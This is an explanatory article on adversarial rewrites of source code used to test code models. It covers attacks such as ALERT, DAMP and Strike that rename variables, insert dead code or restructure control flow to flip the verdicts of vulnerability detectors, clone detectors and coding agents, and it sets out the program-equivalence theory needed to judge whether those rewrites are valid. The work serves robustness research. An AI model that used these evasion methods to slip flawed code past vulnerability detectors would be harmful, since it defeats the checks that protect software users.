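# Checking that adversarial program transformations preserve program semantics

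## Adversarial rewrites of source code and why they must preserve behaviour

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes source code as input, for example to detect security flaws, find duplicated functions or describe in English what a function does. An adversarial rewrite is a changed version of a program, chosen because it makes a code model answer wrongly. Researchers use such rewrites to test how robust code models are. They alter a program's text in a way that should preserve its semantics (what it does when it runs), then check whether the model's answer changes.

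An adversarial rewrite is a valid test of a model only if it preserves the program's behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the model may be right to change its answer. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) checked by hand 39 rewrites that earlier papers had presented as preserving behaviour, and found that 23 of them changed it.

### What code models do

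In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) attacked models on the three tasks that recur in this literature. In vulnerability detection, the model classifies a function as vulnerable or not vulnerable. In clone detection, it judges whether two functions are identical or similar, which in the usual benchmark means that they do the same job. In code summarisation, it writes a sentence describing a function, and evaluators compare that sentence with a reference summary.

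Researchers have attacked CodeBERT more often than any other model; Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) counted it in 15 of the 45 papers they reviewed in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*. Its developers trained it on a large body of code and English text by hiding some of the tokens (words and symbols) and having the model predict them. Other researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of a single task. The model takes in program text as a sequence of pieces, so a variable called `index2dict` enters as `index`, `2` and `dict`.

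Once a C compiler has worked out which declaration a local name refers to, the spelling of the name does not affect what the program does. A code model, however, uses the spelling as part of its evidence about the code. This evidence is often reliable, since programmers tend to call a buffer `buffer`, but a model that relies on it too heavily will make mistakes when the names change.

### A harmless renaming

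Hort and colleagues describe how this looks to a developer. A defect detector passes your code, you change one variable name, and the detector now reports a defect. A short C function from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, shows a real case:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

A vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT classified this function correctly. ALERT, the attack that Yang and colleagues introduced, then renamed the parameter:

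```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)
{
    return queue->offset == 0;
}
```

The detector now gave the wrong answer, although the function still does the same thing: it takes a pointer to a `Buffer`, reads the field `offset` and reports whether that field is zero. The attack renamed the parameter both where the function declares it and where it uses it, and no other variable in the function was called `queue`. Callers pass the argument by position, so they need no change.

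An older attack, MHM, renamed the same parameter to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. That rewrite also leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, though a human reviewer would object to the name. Yang and colleagues wanted names that look natural to programmers, and they asked four people to rate the results. However, naturalness is separate from validity. A rewrite is valid if it still compiles and behaves as the original does, under a stated definition of behaviour, so it can be valid with an ugly name or break the program with a plausible one.

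### The main families of rewrite

Most attacks use transformations from four families. The counts below come from Hort and colleagues' survey of 28 publications, and a publication can appear in several rows.

| Family | Example | Publications (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `buffer` becomes `queue` | 25 (variables) |
| Inserting dead code | add `if (0) { ... }` or an unused variable | 12 (dead code), 10 (unused variable) |
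| Restructuring control flow | a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop | 9 |
| Reordering statements | `a = 1; b = 2;` becomes `b = 2; a = 1;` | 5 |

The larger review by Asgari and colleagues gives a similar ranking, with renaming in 86.5% of papers, dead-code insertion in 64.5% and control-flow changes in 58%. They suggest that renaming and dead code are popular because both give the attacker a lot of freedom. An attacker can put almost any word into a variable name, including words typical of programs with a different label.

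"Dead code" can mean code that never runs, such as the body of `if (0) { ... }`, or code that may well run but doesn't affect anything observable, such as the declaration of an unused variable. Asgari and colleagues define dead code as code that never executes, but they also include unused variables and even print statements.

Print statements show how much such loose usage can matter. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) tested eight rewrites that they classed as semantics-preserving, measuring how far each one lowered the score of code2seq, a model used here to predict the names of Java functions. When they optimised each rewrite against the model, inserting a print statement did the most damage, lowering F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by 10.2 points from 41.4. Wrapping code in a try/catch block lowered it by 7.8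 points, and renaming a local variable by only 2.5. The two most effective rewrites against this model therefore added a line of output and changed how the program handles errors, and whether those changes preserve behaviour depends on what one counts as behaviour.

### How an attack searches for a rewrite

An attack usually tries more than one rewrite. ALERT first estimates how much each variable matters. For each occurrence of a name, it substitutes a placeholder for an unknown word and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops, then adds up the drops for each variable. It then goes through the variables from the highest total to the lowest, trying a list of substitute names for each and keeping the one that lowers the model's confidence most. It stops when the model's answer changes. If it runs out of variables first, it uses a genetic algorithm to search for combinations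 of new names.

More recent attacks combine the families. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces Strike, which works through all four in order, changing dead code, then control structures, statement order and finally names. For the structural steps, a parser cuts the function into blocks and a large language model writes ten candidate versions of each block. Strike discards candidates that do not parse, keeps the five most similar to the original, and tries them on the target model. It instructs the language model that inserted lines must not perform input or output, modify existing variables or throw exceptions, but this does not guarantee that the generated code complies. For reordering, Strike also rejects candidates that appear to move the use of a variable ahead of its definition.

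Both attacks guide their search by the model's performance on the correct answer, which does not measure whether a candidate preserves the program's behaviour. Preserving behaviour depends entirely on the rules and filters that decide which candidates the search may consider. If these let through a few broken programs, and the breakage also shifts the model's answer, the search will tend to find and keep them.

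### The attack success rate

Researchers usually report one headline number. Yang and colleagues define it as

ASR = |{x ∈ X : M(x′) ≠ M(x)}| / |X|

Here M is the model under attack, x is a piece of code and x′ is the attack's rewrite of it. The set X contains only code that has at least one local variable and that the model classified correctly before the attack. The second restriction makes sense because the attack did not cause errors that the model was already making. The formula gives the fraction of X for which the model's answer changed.

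The formula for attack success rate has no term for validity. Suppose X holds 100 functions and an attack flips the model's answer on 54 of them. The rate is 54%, even if 20 of those 54 rewrites do not compile. Yang and colleagues took precautions when generating their rewrites, but the formula does not account for them. A corrected rate would count a flip in the numerator only if x′ also passed a validity check.

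Studies count successful attacks differently for summaries, since two good summaries of one function seldom match word for word. Du and colleagues call an attack successful when the new summary has a score of 0 against the reference on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. Duan and colleagues use the same threshold and attack only code whose summary scored above zero before the rewrite. A score of zero shows that the wording is far from the reference, which does not necessarily mean that the new summary is false.

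The pre-2025 attacks are now mainly of historical interest, and their success rates are hard to compare across papers even if all the rewrites were valid. Yang and colleagues reported that ALERT succeeded on 53.62% of the code it attacked when the target was CodeBERT and the task was vulnerability detection. A year later, Du and colleagues ran the same attack on the same base model and task and got 4.23%, but they used different data. Their fine-tuned model reached 98.70% accuracy on a Java test suite, whereas Yang and colleagues' model reached 63.76% on C functions from two open-source projects.

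### From a changed answer to a wrong answer

What an attack paper wants to conclude is that the model made a mistake. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The model gave the correct answer y for the original program x.
2. The rewrite x′ behaves as x does, so y is also the correct answer for x′.
3. The model gave some other answer for x′.
4. Therefore the model is wrong about x′.

If a model's answer changes when a program is rewritten without changing its behaviour, the model is wrong. This argument is attractive because nobody has to label the rewritten program x′ again. Software engineers call the technique metamorphic testing, and Asgari and colleagues explain it with the sine function. A tester who does not know the value of sin(x) can still check that a program returns the same result for x and for π − x. In tests of code models, the equivalence of the two programs likewise serves, in their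 words, as "an implicit oracle".

An oracle of this kind has to be true. A tester who mistakenly expected sin(x) and sin(π + x) to agree would report faults in a correct program. The same problem arises here when step 2 fails. If a rewrite of `buffer_empty` also changed `== 0` to `!= 0`, the function would test whether the buffer's offset is nonzero, and a model that changed its summary to match would be right. An evaluator still using the old reference summary could nonetheless record a successful attack.

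The problem is more serious in vulnerability detection. Suppose a function copies input into a fixed-size array without checking the input's length, and a careless control-flow rewrite puts the copy inside a branch that never runs. The flaw can no longer do any harm, so the detector correctly classifies the function as not vulnerable, but the formula still adds one to the attacker's score. In clone detection, a rewrite that changes one function of a pair may make the two no longer clones, but the label stays the same. Duan and colleagues, for instance, follow earlier practice and rewrite only the first function, leaving the second function and the label unchanged.

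Rewrites that do not compile also fail, because they have no behaviour to compare and a model's answer about them gives little evidence of how it treats working code.

Step 2 claims both that the program's behaviour stayed the same and that the correct answer therefore stayed the same too. The second property, called label preservation, can sometimes hold without the first. Asgari and colleagues cite work on type inference, where the model predicts the type of a variable. Changing one integer to another alters what the program computes, but the variable is still an integer. For vulnerability detection, clone detection and summarisation, the answer depends much more closely on what the code does, which is why Ramakrishnan and colleagues and Du and colleagues both require attacks to preserve behaviour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also point out that code has no counterpart to the imperceptible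 change of a few pixels in an image. Any edit to a program is visible, so attackers need some other limit on their edits and chose to require that behaviour be preserved.

### The assumption in DAMP

How much work does it take to stay within that limit? One of the first attacks on code models came with an optimistic answer. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, introduced an attack known as DAMP, which uses the model's own gradients to choose a new name. It represents the current name as a vector v̄ with a 1 in that name's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and takes a step

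v′ = v̄ − η ∇J(θ, c, y_bad)

where c is the code, θ the model's fixed parameters, y_bad the wrong answer that the attacker wants, J the model's loss for that answer, ∇ the gradient with respect to v̄, and η the step size. The attack then picks the name with the largest entry in v′, puts it into the program and queries the model, repeating if necessary.

The main example in "Adversarial Examples for Models of Code" is a Java sorting method, which the model code2vec named `sort` with 98.54% confidence. Renaming the parameter `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`. Adding an unused declaration, `int upperhexdigits;`, instead changed it to `escape`. Overall, the attack forced a chosen wrong answer in up to 89% of cases and some wrong answer in 94%.

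Yefet and colleagues considered other rewrites, such as reordering independent statements, but set them aside because they would need deeper analysis of the program. They wrote that renaming and dead-code insertion "can be safely applied without any semantic analysis". This seems plausible because changing a local name everywhere seems to require only text replacement, and a variable that nothing uses seems unable to affect anything.

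Some renamings are unsafe, and in practice they took more care than the sentence suggests. In a later version of the paper, they report checking that a new name did not collide with an existing variable, which requires knowing which names are already in use. ALERT added further rules. It renames only local variables that the snippet itself defines and initialises, skips any whose name matches a field, and accepts only new names that are not keywords and have never occurred in the code.

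Several papers from 2026 do not guarantee that their rewrites preserve behaviour. Duan and colleagues do not claim formal equivalence for Strike, and they count a success only if the final variant passes their static checks. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, also do not claim that their rewrites are formally equivalent at run time. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026), which uses automated rewrites to train models, acknowledges that rare edge cases may alter behaviour and that the affected share is expected to be small but has not been measured.

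Whether rewrites preserve behaviour still matters because they still change results. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), a CodeBERT clone detector's F1 score fell by 46.77 points on one benchmark after a series of combined rewrites. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested far stronger systems, current coding agents that included ones running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Six standard rewrites cut the agents' average success rate from 32.8% to 26.9%, and rewrites modelled on ordinary development work cut it to 19.1%. When the researchers chained several rewrites, they re-ran a known exploit after every step to confirm that the vulnerability remained.

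## What counts as the same behaviour

Two programs behave the same if an observer cannot tell them apart. Any definition must therefore specify what the observer can see (return values, printed text, crashes, running time) and in which runs. Papers on code models define this differently, so a rewrite can be valid under one paper's definition but not another's.

### Five definitions

Let P be the original program, Q the rewrite, and obs(P, x) everything the observer records when P runs on input x. This record includes at least the value P returns or the fact that P never finishes.

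| Notion | Definition |
|---|---|
| Contextual equivalence | obs(C[P]) = obs(C[Q]) for every surrounding program C |
| Functional equivalence | obs(P, x) = obs(Q, x) for every input x |
| Equivalence on a test set T | obs(P, x) = obs(Q, x) for every x in T |
| Verdict equivalence | v(obs(P, x)) = v(obs(Q, x)) for every x in T, where v reduces a run to a verdict |
| Label preservation | g(P) = g(Q), where g gives the correct answer to the task |

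The surrounding program C in contextual equivalence is, in the words of *An Introduction to Logical Relations* (2019), "a complete program with exactly one hole in it", and C[P] is that program with P in the hole. The usual formula, as *Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* (2024) gives it, records nothing except whether the whole program stops:

P ≃ Q iff, for every C, C[P] terminates ⇔ C[Q] terminates

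Recording only termination can still reveal differences in what programs return, because the programs are compared in every context. If P returns 3 where Q returns 4, some context runs the code in its hole and loops forever if the result is 3, so it terminates with Q but not with P.

Functional equivalence compares the outputs of two pieces of code for the same inputs and ignores the surrounding program. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) uses this definition for a benchmark of Python program pairs. The paper treats a mergesort and an insertion sort as equivalent because both return the same sorted list.

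Nobody can run a program on every input, so researchers compare runs on a finite set. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* describes matching behaviour on such a set as equivalence "modulo the given tests". Verdict equivalence compares even less of each run, perhaps only whether a unit test passed or what kind of error a sanitizer reported. A sanitizer is a set of checks that a compiler adds to a program to report errors, such as memory errors, at run time.

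A transformation preserves labels if the correct answer to the task stays the same, even if the program behaves differently when run. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) calls a transformation t "semantic preserving" if g(c) = g(t(c)) for every c in the dataset, where g(c) is 1 if the code c contains a vulnerability and 0 if it does not. Other papers use the same phrase for transformations that preserve the program's behaviour.

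### Which definition implies which

Contextual equivalence implies functional equivalence, because one possible context just calls the function on x and reports what happened. Functional equivalence implies equivalence on any test set, which in turn implies equal verdicts on it. None of these implications runs backwards. Take this C function:

```c
int is_zero(int n) { return n == 0; }
```

- Suppose a rewrite adds `calls++`, where `calls` is a global unsigned counter. The function still returns the same value for every `n`, but a surrounding program that prints `calls` afterwards will print something else. The two versions are functionally equivalent if the observer records only return values, and they are not contextually equivalent.
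- Changing `n == 0` to `n <= 0` makes no difference on a test set containing 0 and 5. It does on −1.
- A version that returns 2 instead of 1 when `n` is zero still passes the test `assert(is_zero(0))`, because C treats any nonzero value as true. The verdicts agree and the results don't.

Two programs with equal results are guaranteed to produce the same sanitizer reports only if the observer records memory errors as part of the result. For example, a function that reads one element past the end of an array and discards the value can return the same value as a version without that read, but a sanitizer reports an error only for the first.

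Label preservation does not fit into this chain. Changing `==` to `!=` in `is_zero` makes the function fail every sensible test, but neither version contains a vulnerability, so the label for vulnerability detection stays the same. Conversely, replacing a mergesort with an insertion sort preserves the outputs but makes the summary "sorts the list with mergesort" false. Preserving behaviour guarantees the same label only if the label depends solely on the behaviour that the observer records.

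In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) describes "preservation of a specification", which is closely related to label preservation. Under this criterion, a compiler may change what a program does as long as the program still meets its specification. If the specification is to print a prime number, the compiler may turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11.

### Print statements, exception handlers and other hard cases

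Which contexts matter depends on who is observing the program. *Processes, Systems and Tests* (2020) notes that programmers use contexts to build larger programs, users use them to supply input and read output, and testers or attackers use them to compare or disrupt programs. It therefore argues that several notions of equivalence should coexist. Most of the disputed rewrites in the attack literature are ones where these observers would disagree about whether the behaviour is the same.

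Ramakrishnan and colleagues insert a single call to `System.out.println`, with a string of the attacker's choosing, at the beginning or end of a Java method. The call does not change the return value, but Leroy counts the sequence of input and output operations as part of a program's behaviour, and by that standard the rewrite is invalid. A surrounding Java program can also detect the change by redirecting standard output and reading it. The extra line hardly matters for predicting the method's name, because a stray message does not change what the method should be called. Its position can matter more. If the line follows a final `return`, a Java compiler rejects it as unreachable, while in Python it never runs.

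Whether wrapping code in try/catch preserves its behaviour depends on what the catch block does, so a description that leaves this out can't settle whether the rewrite is valid. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' version, the catch block rethrows the caught exception. If the same exception reaches the caller, an observer who records return values and exceptions sees no difference. With an empty catch block, a method that used to fail on bad input would continue without reporting an error. Throwing a new type of exception is also risky, since a caller written to catch `IOException` may no longer catch it.

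Most definitions ignore running time. *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, Svoboda's draft for the C standards committee, explains that the as-if rule lets C compilers change how a program operates if its observable behaviour stays the same. But running time can affect the correct label. A password check that stops at the first wrong character returns the same answers as one that always compares every character, yet its timing reveals how much of a guess was right. Swapping one for the other preserves every output but changes whether the function should be labelled vulnerable. A slower algorithm can also make a passing test time out.

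Risse and Böhme's eleven transformations include renaming the function and reordering its parameters. Both leave any flaw in the function's body in place, so both can meet Risse and Böhme's definition. Neither is safe in a larger program unless the rewrite also updates the callers. After a renaming, the callers still use the old name, and the program usually fails to build. Reordering parameters can be worse because, if two of them have the same type, the old calls still compile but pass the values in the wrong places.

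Benchmarks make this harder to judge because they often contain functions cut from their files. Nobody can tell whether renaming a function breaks something without seeing its callers, or whether two calls inside it can be swapped without seeing the functions they call. Duan and colleagues give this as their reason for not claiming formal equivalence. A snippet has no definite behaviour without the rest of its file, which in C includes the macros. Requiring a rewrite to be valid in every possible surrounding file would rule out many harmless rewrites, such as swapping two calls that never affect each other in the real project.

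### Undefined behaviour

On some runs a C program has no required behaviour at all. Undefined behaviour is what follows when a program performs an operation, such as an out-of-bounds write, for which the C standard "imposes no requirements". Svoboda gives this example:

```c
int a[5], x;
scanf("%i", &x);
a[x] = 0;
```

The program is well defined if the user types a number from 0 to 4. If the user types 42, the standard permits a crash, silent damage to other data, or no visible effect. Undefined behaviour is therefore a property of particular runs, and the same program can be well defined on all its other inputs. Output that the program produces before the faulty operation must still appear as the standard specifies.

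Compilers use this freedom. Svoboda considers a program that sets `y = 0` if `x` is out of range and then executes `a[x] = 0` regardless. The compiler may delete the range check and the assignment to `y`, because they affect only runs that are about to become undefined. Such effects often disappear at lower optimisation levels. So on the input that triggers a bug, an original and its rewrite may differ because of the compiler or agree by chance.

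Work on compiler correctness offers precise definitions for this situation, but they serve another purpose. Leroy's strongest notion requires the source program and the compiled program to have exactly the same set of possible behaviours, including "going wrong" on an undefined operation. He considers it too strong for a compiler. C allows several evaluation orders for an expression, for instance, and a compiler has to pick one. A compiler should also be free to delete a division whose result nothing uses, even if the divisor might be zero. He therefore also defines a weaker condition, given here with P as the original and Q as the new version:

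Safe(P) ⇒ for every behaviour B, if Q can show B, then P can show B

Safe(P) means that none of P's possible behaviours goes wrong. If some input can trigger a memory bug in P, Safe(P) is false, so the condition holds whatever Q does, even if Q is an empty program.

The correctness theorem for CompCert, the C compiler that Leroy verified, also covers faulty programs. According to *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022), the compiled code may "improve" on a source program that goes wrong, provided it keeps the observable events before the fault. The fault itself may disappear, and *Mechanized semantics* (2010) notes that compilers routinely optimise such faults away. This is acceptable to a compiler's users, but a researcher testing a vulnerability detector needs the transformed program to keep the bug.

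### Showing that the bug survives

Svoboda suggests a rewrite of the array example for programmers who cannot guarantee that `x` is in range:

```c
int a[5];
if (x >= 0 && x < 5)
  a[x] = 0;
```

For `x` from 0 to 4, the rewrite stores a zero, as the original did. For any other `x`, the original's behaviour was undefined, so any behaviour in the rewrite is consistent with it. Ordinary tests pass on both versions. But the rewrite removes the out-of-bounds write, so a detector that labels the original vulnerable and the rewrite not vulnerable is correct on both.

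Security patches often look like this. Risse and Böhme call changes that add or remove a vulnerability "label inverting", and they collected about 13,100 vulnerable C functions together with their patched versions. Six detectors trained on a standard dataset did worse on average than random guessing at distinguishing the vulnerable functions from the patched ones. If an attack evaluation accepted such changes as valid rewrites, it would penalise a model for correctly recognising that a vulnerability had been repaired.

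Rewrites that imitate normal development risk repairing the vulnerability by accident. The catalogue in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* includes adding checks before memory operations, replacing fixed-size buffers with containers and supplying defaults for missing input. A maintainer might make any of these changes to fix a bug, so re-running the known exploit is especially important for these rewrites.

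The researchers also inspected 63 rewrites in three projects by hand and judged 58 of them functionally equivalent to the original. The other five changed the handling of `NULL`. In the compression library c-blosc2, passing `NULL` as a compressor name crashes the original code, but the rewritten code uses a default compressor. The researchers still counted this as preserving functionality because their exploit is always a non-empty file. That is reasonable for the one vulnerability under study, but the two versions are not functionally equivalent, and a detector of null-pointer crashes would be correct to classify them differently.

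Replaying an exploit can prove that a rewritten program is still vulnerable, because one bad input is enough to make it so. No finite number of clean runs can prove that a harmless function is still harmless, since that is a claim about all inputs. Duan and colleagues' tests on the Juliet suite reflect this difference by requiring a vulnerable program to keep the same category of sanitizer report or crash, and a benign one to finish cleanly with the same output on the available tests.

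An attack can be scored wrongly even when the rewrite preserves behaviour, because the dataset's label may be wrong. Risse and Böhme checked 100 randomly chosen functions that a widely used dataset labels as vulnerable. They found a vulnerability in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the remaining 9 within ten minutes each. Suppose a model classifies one of those 23 harmless functions as vulnerable, as the dataset does, and a renaming that preserves behaviour changes its prediction to "not vulnerable". The evaluator would record a successful attack, although the prediction went from wrong to right.

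### Why no procedure can decide every case

It would be convenient to have a program that takes any P and Q and always reports correctly whether they are functionally equivalent. No such program can exist. Suppose one did, and call it Equal. Take any program M and any input w for it, and write two functions:

```c
int f(int x) { return 0; }
int g(int x) { run(M, w); return 0; }
```

Here `run` simulates M on w and discards anything M prints or returns. If M halts on w, g returns 0 for every `x`, just as f does; otherwise g never returns. The two functions are therefore equivalent exactly when M halts on w, so Equal(f, g) would determine whether M halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so Equal cannot exist.

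These two functions are a realistic example, because g is f with an added call whose result is never used, and this is a standard way to add dead code. Whether the insertion is valid depends on whether the call finishes.

The proof assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but their finite memory makes equivalence little easier to check in practice. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion comparisons a second would take almost 600 years. Comparing two programs on a finite test set is feasible if the tester sets a time limit, but "did not finish within ten seconds" then has to count as a result.

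Every practical check either accepts some invalid rewrites or fails to approve some valid ones. Testing can prove that two programs differ, but it accepts invalid rewrites whose differences the tests do not trigger. Leroy says that validators, tools that compare a compiler's input with its output, should return "false" whenever they cannot establish equivalence. Such a tool never approves an invalid rewrite if its reasoning is sound, but it rejects some valid ones or leaves them undecided.

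The impossibility result concerns arbitrary pairs of programs, but Leroy notes that a validator can be complete for a particular family of transformations. Renaming local variables is a promising family. In preprocessed C code, a checker can work out which declaration each name refers to before and after the change, and confirm every renaming that keeps those references the same.

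## Renaming: shadowing, capture and name collisions

The spelling of a name does not settle which declaration it refers to, because one program often uses the same name for several things.

A declaration introduces a name, and its scope is the part of the program where the name can refer to it. A use's binding is its link to the declaration it refers to. A C compiler finds that declaration by searching outwards from the innermost block around the use until it reaches a declaration of the name. If an inner and an outer declaration have the same name, the inner one shadows the outer one, so uses in the inner scope refer to the inner declaration.

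Capture occurs when a rewrite changes which declaration a use of a name refers to. A name collision occurs when two declarations in one scope end up with the same name, or when a new name matches a keyword, macro or library name.

### Two C functions

Cohen (2016), in *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct*, shows the difference between shadowing and capture with a pair of small programs. Here is one of them:

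```c
int x;
int f(int y) { return y + x; }
```

Suppose the global `x` holds 10, so that `f(3)` returns 13. Renaming the global to `y` gives this:

```c
int y;
int f(int y) { return y + y; }
```

Now `f(3)` returns 6 because the parameter has captured a reference that previously read the global. The program still compiles with no sign of the error.

In Cohen's other program, the function is `int f(int y) { return y + 1; }`. Here too, renaming the global `x` to `y` makes the parameter shadow the global, but `f` never reads the global, so `f(3)` returns 4 before and after the renaming. Shadowing is therefore not an error in itself, and a check that rejected every new case of it would also reject valid renamings.

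Cohen built a renaming tool for C, with a machine-checked proof, that makes this distinction. To rename a global `x` to `y`, it looks at whether each function declares either name as a parameter or local variable:

| Function declares `x` | Function declares `y` | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | renames `x` in the body, but refuses if `y` already occurs there |
| no | yes | refuses if `x` occurs in the body, because `y` would capture it; otherwise leaves the body alone |
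| yes | no | leaves the body alone, but refuses if `y` occurs there |
| yes | yes | leaves the body alone |

The refusal in the third row applies to programs that do not compile before the renaming. If the body uses a `y` that nothing declares, renaming the global to `y` supplies the missing declaration, and the program then compiles. Cohen reports that Eclipse and Visual Assist, two widely used programming tools, perform the renaming in this case.

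The tool also rejects some valid renamings because it works on a representation of the program that treats every local variable as if the function declared it at the top. For example, if a function increments the global `x` and later opens a block with its own `y`, the tool rejects a renaming that gives both variables the same name, even though no capture could happen in the source file.

### When a renaming is valid

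Erdweg, van der Storm and Dai (2014), in *Capture-Avoiding and Hygienic Program Transformations (incl. Proofs)*, represent the bindings of a program as a name graph, G = (V, ρ). V is the set of all occurrences of names, and ρ maps each use to its declaration. The graph identifies occurrences by labels and not by their spelling, so it can be compared before and after a renaming. Let ρ be the map for the original program and ρ′ the map for the renamed one. The renaming is valid if three conditions hold:

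1. ρ′(u) = ρ(u) for every use u.
2. No scope declares a name twice, and the new name is legal in the language.
3. Nothing can observe the old or new name at run time.

In Cohen's first program, the use of `x` in `f` refers to the global before the renaming and to the parameter afterwards, which violates condition 1. In the other program, every use still refers to the same declaration after the renaming.

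These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A capture does not change the program's behavior if the code containing it never runs, or if the two variables always hold the same value. A checker that enforces the conditions will therefore reject a few usable rewrites.

Condition 3 matters little for local variables in C, since a running program has no ordinary way to look up their names. It matters more for global variables because, as Cohen points out, a linked library can access them by name. If a library function sets a global `a` and someone renames `a` to `b` in the main program only, the library and the program no longer share that variable. Cohen's tool cannot inspect compiled libraries, so its guarantee rests on the assumption that they use neither name.

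In *A Comprehensive Approach to Naming and Accessibility in Refactoring Java Programs*, Schäfer, Thies and colleagues (2011) count a renaming as correct if it preserves bindings. They note that this "does not quite imply behavior preservation" because Java programs can use reflection to find out the names of classes, fields and methods while they run. Python programs can also look up names by reflection.

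### Replacing text or tokens

Many renaming scripts never work out the bindings. They search for the old name and replace it. The following C function shows what can go wrong. It prints a field called `n` from a structure that another file declares:

```c
int show(struct item *n) {
    return printf("n = %d\n", n->n);
}
```

Suppose an attack renames the parameter `n` to `p`. The call to `printf` then depends on how the script searches:

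| What the script replaces | Resulting call |
|---|---|
| every letter `n` | `priptf("p = %d\p", p->p)` |
| every whole word `n` | `printf("p = %d\p", p->p)` |
| every identifier token `n` | `printf("n = %d\n", p->p)` |
| only uses bound to the parameter | `printf("n = %d\n", p->n)` |

Replacing every letter `n` with `p` also turns `int` into `ipt`, so the result does not compile. A whole-word search avoids that but still changes the message string, including the `n` in the newline code `\n`. Replacing only identifier tokens leaves strings alone but still changes the field name after the arrow (`->`). The compiler rejects the result if the structure has no field `p`; otherwise, the program compiles and prints the wrong field.

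Leaving all strings unchanged can also be wrong. In Python, the formatted string `f"{v}"` uses the variable `v`, so a renamer that skips it leaves a reference to a name that may no longer exist.

A new name can also break the program. The parameter of `show` can't be renamed to `return`, which is a keyword, or to `printf`, because the `printf` call in the body would then refer to the parameter, which is not a function.

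### Fields and inheritance in Java

A Java name can refer to a local variable, a field of the current class, or a field inherited from a superclass in another file. Java also allows a class inside a method, and its fields can capture references to the method's variables. Schäfer (2010), in *Specification, Implementation and Verification of Refactorings*, describes a method with a local variable `y` that holds 23. Inside the method, an anonymous class has a field `x` that holds 42 and a method that prints `y`. When Schäfer used Eclipse to rename `y` to `x`, it made the change without a warning, and the program then printed 42 instead of 23.

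Renaming a method can also make it capture calls meant for another method. *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, the SafeRefactor paper, gives an example. A class imports the library method `valueOf` from `String`, and its call `valueOf(23)` returns the text "23". The class also has a method `m` that always returns "42". When Eclipse 3.4 renamed `m` to `valueOf`, the call went to the renamed method and returned "42".

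Inheritance can change behaviour even when the compiler resolves every use to the same declaration. Schäfer and colleagues give this example:

```java
class A {
    int m() { return 23; }
    int f() { A a = new B(); return a.m(); }
}
class B extends A {
    int m() { return 42; }
}
```

`f` returns 42, because `a` holds an object of class `B` and `B` overrides `m`. Renaming `B`'s method to `n` removes the override, so `f` returns 23. The compiler resolves the call `a.m()` to the declaration in `A` both times, and Java chooses between `A`'s method and an override only at run time. Renaming methods must therefore also preserve which methods each method overrides. Renaming local variables cannot change this.

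### Names at run time in Python

A Python compiler checks far less than a Java or C compiler, so invalid renamings often go unnoticed until the code runs. Consider this function:

```python
limit = 10

def clip(v):
    result = min(v, limit)
    return result
```

`clip(50)` returns 10. Each of the following renamings changes a local name consistently, and Python accepts all the resulting files:

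| Renaming | Line in the new version | Result of `clip(50)` |
|---|---|---|
| `v` to `limit` | `result = min(limit, limit)` | 50 |
| `result` to `limit` | `limit = min(v, limit)` | error: local variable read before it has a value |
| `v` to `min` | `result = min(min, limit)` | error: a number is not a function |

The error in the second row occurs because Python treats a name as local throughout a function if the function assigns to it anywhere in its body, unless a `global` statement declares it global. The new assignment to `limit` therefore captures the use of the global on the same line.

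Renaming a parameter can break callers even if the new name isn't already in use. Python lets callers pass arguments by name, as in `clip(v=50)`, and this call fails if the parameter is no longer called `v`. Parameter names are therefore part of a function's interface in Python, unlike in C, and an attack that has access only to the function can't check whether any caller relies on them.

Reflection causes similar failures. `getattr(obj, "size")` reads the field whose name is the string "size", and a renamer that follows ordinary uses of the field will miss this one. Python also looks up certain methods by name. In *Bugs in the Shadows*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used Rope, a Python refactoring library, to rename a method from `__lt__` to `compare`. Python calls `__lt__` to evaluate `a < b`, so comparing two objects of the class with `<` raised an error.

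### Rebuilding references in Java

Most refactoring tools decide whether a renaming is safe by checking a list of preconditions, such as "the class has no field with the new name". Schäfer argues that such lists are hard to get right, because their writers have to work backwards from the language's lookup rules. A list can miss a capture, or it can forbid a renaming that a small adjustment would make valid. Here is a case that needs an adjustment:

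```java
class A {
    int x;
    A(int newX) { x = newX; }
}
```

Renaming `newX` to `x` by replacement produces `x = x`, which assigns the parameter to itself and leaves the field at zero. Schäfer's method avoids this as follows:

1. Record the declaration that every name binds to. Here `x` binds to the field and `newX` to the parameter.
2. Change the name in the declaration, which gives `A(int x)`.
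3. At each use, construct a reference that binds to the recorded declaration. The parameter is now `x`, and the field has to be `this.x`.
4. If no such reference exists, abandon the renaming.

The result is `this.x = x`, which behaves as the original did. Step 3 depends on a function that reverses name lookup. Let lookupₚ(r) be the declaration that a reference r binds to at position p in the program, and let accessₚ(d) be the reference that the tool constructs for a declaration d. The method is correct if

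lookupₚ(accessₚ(d)) = d

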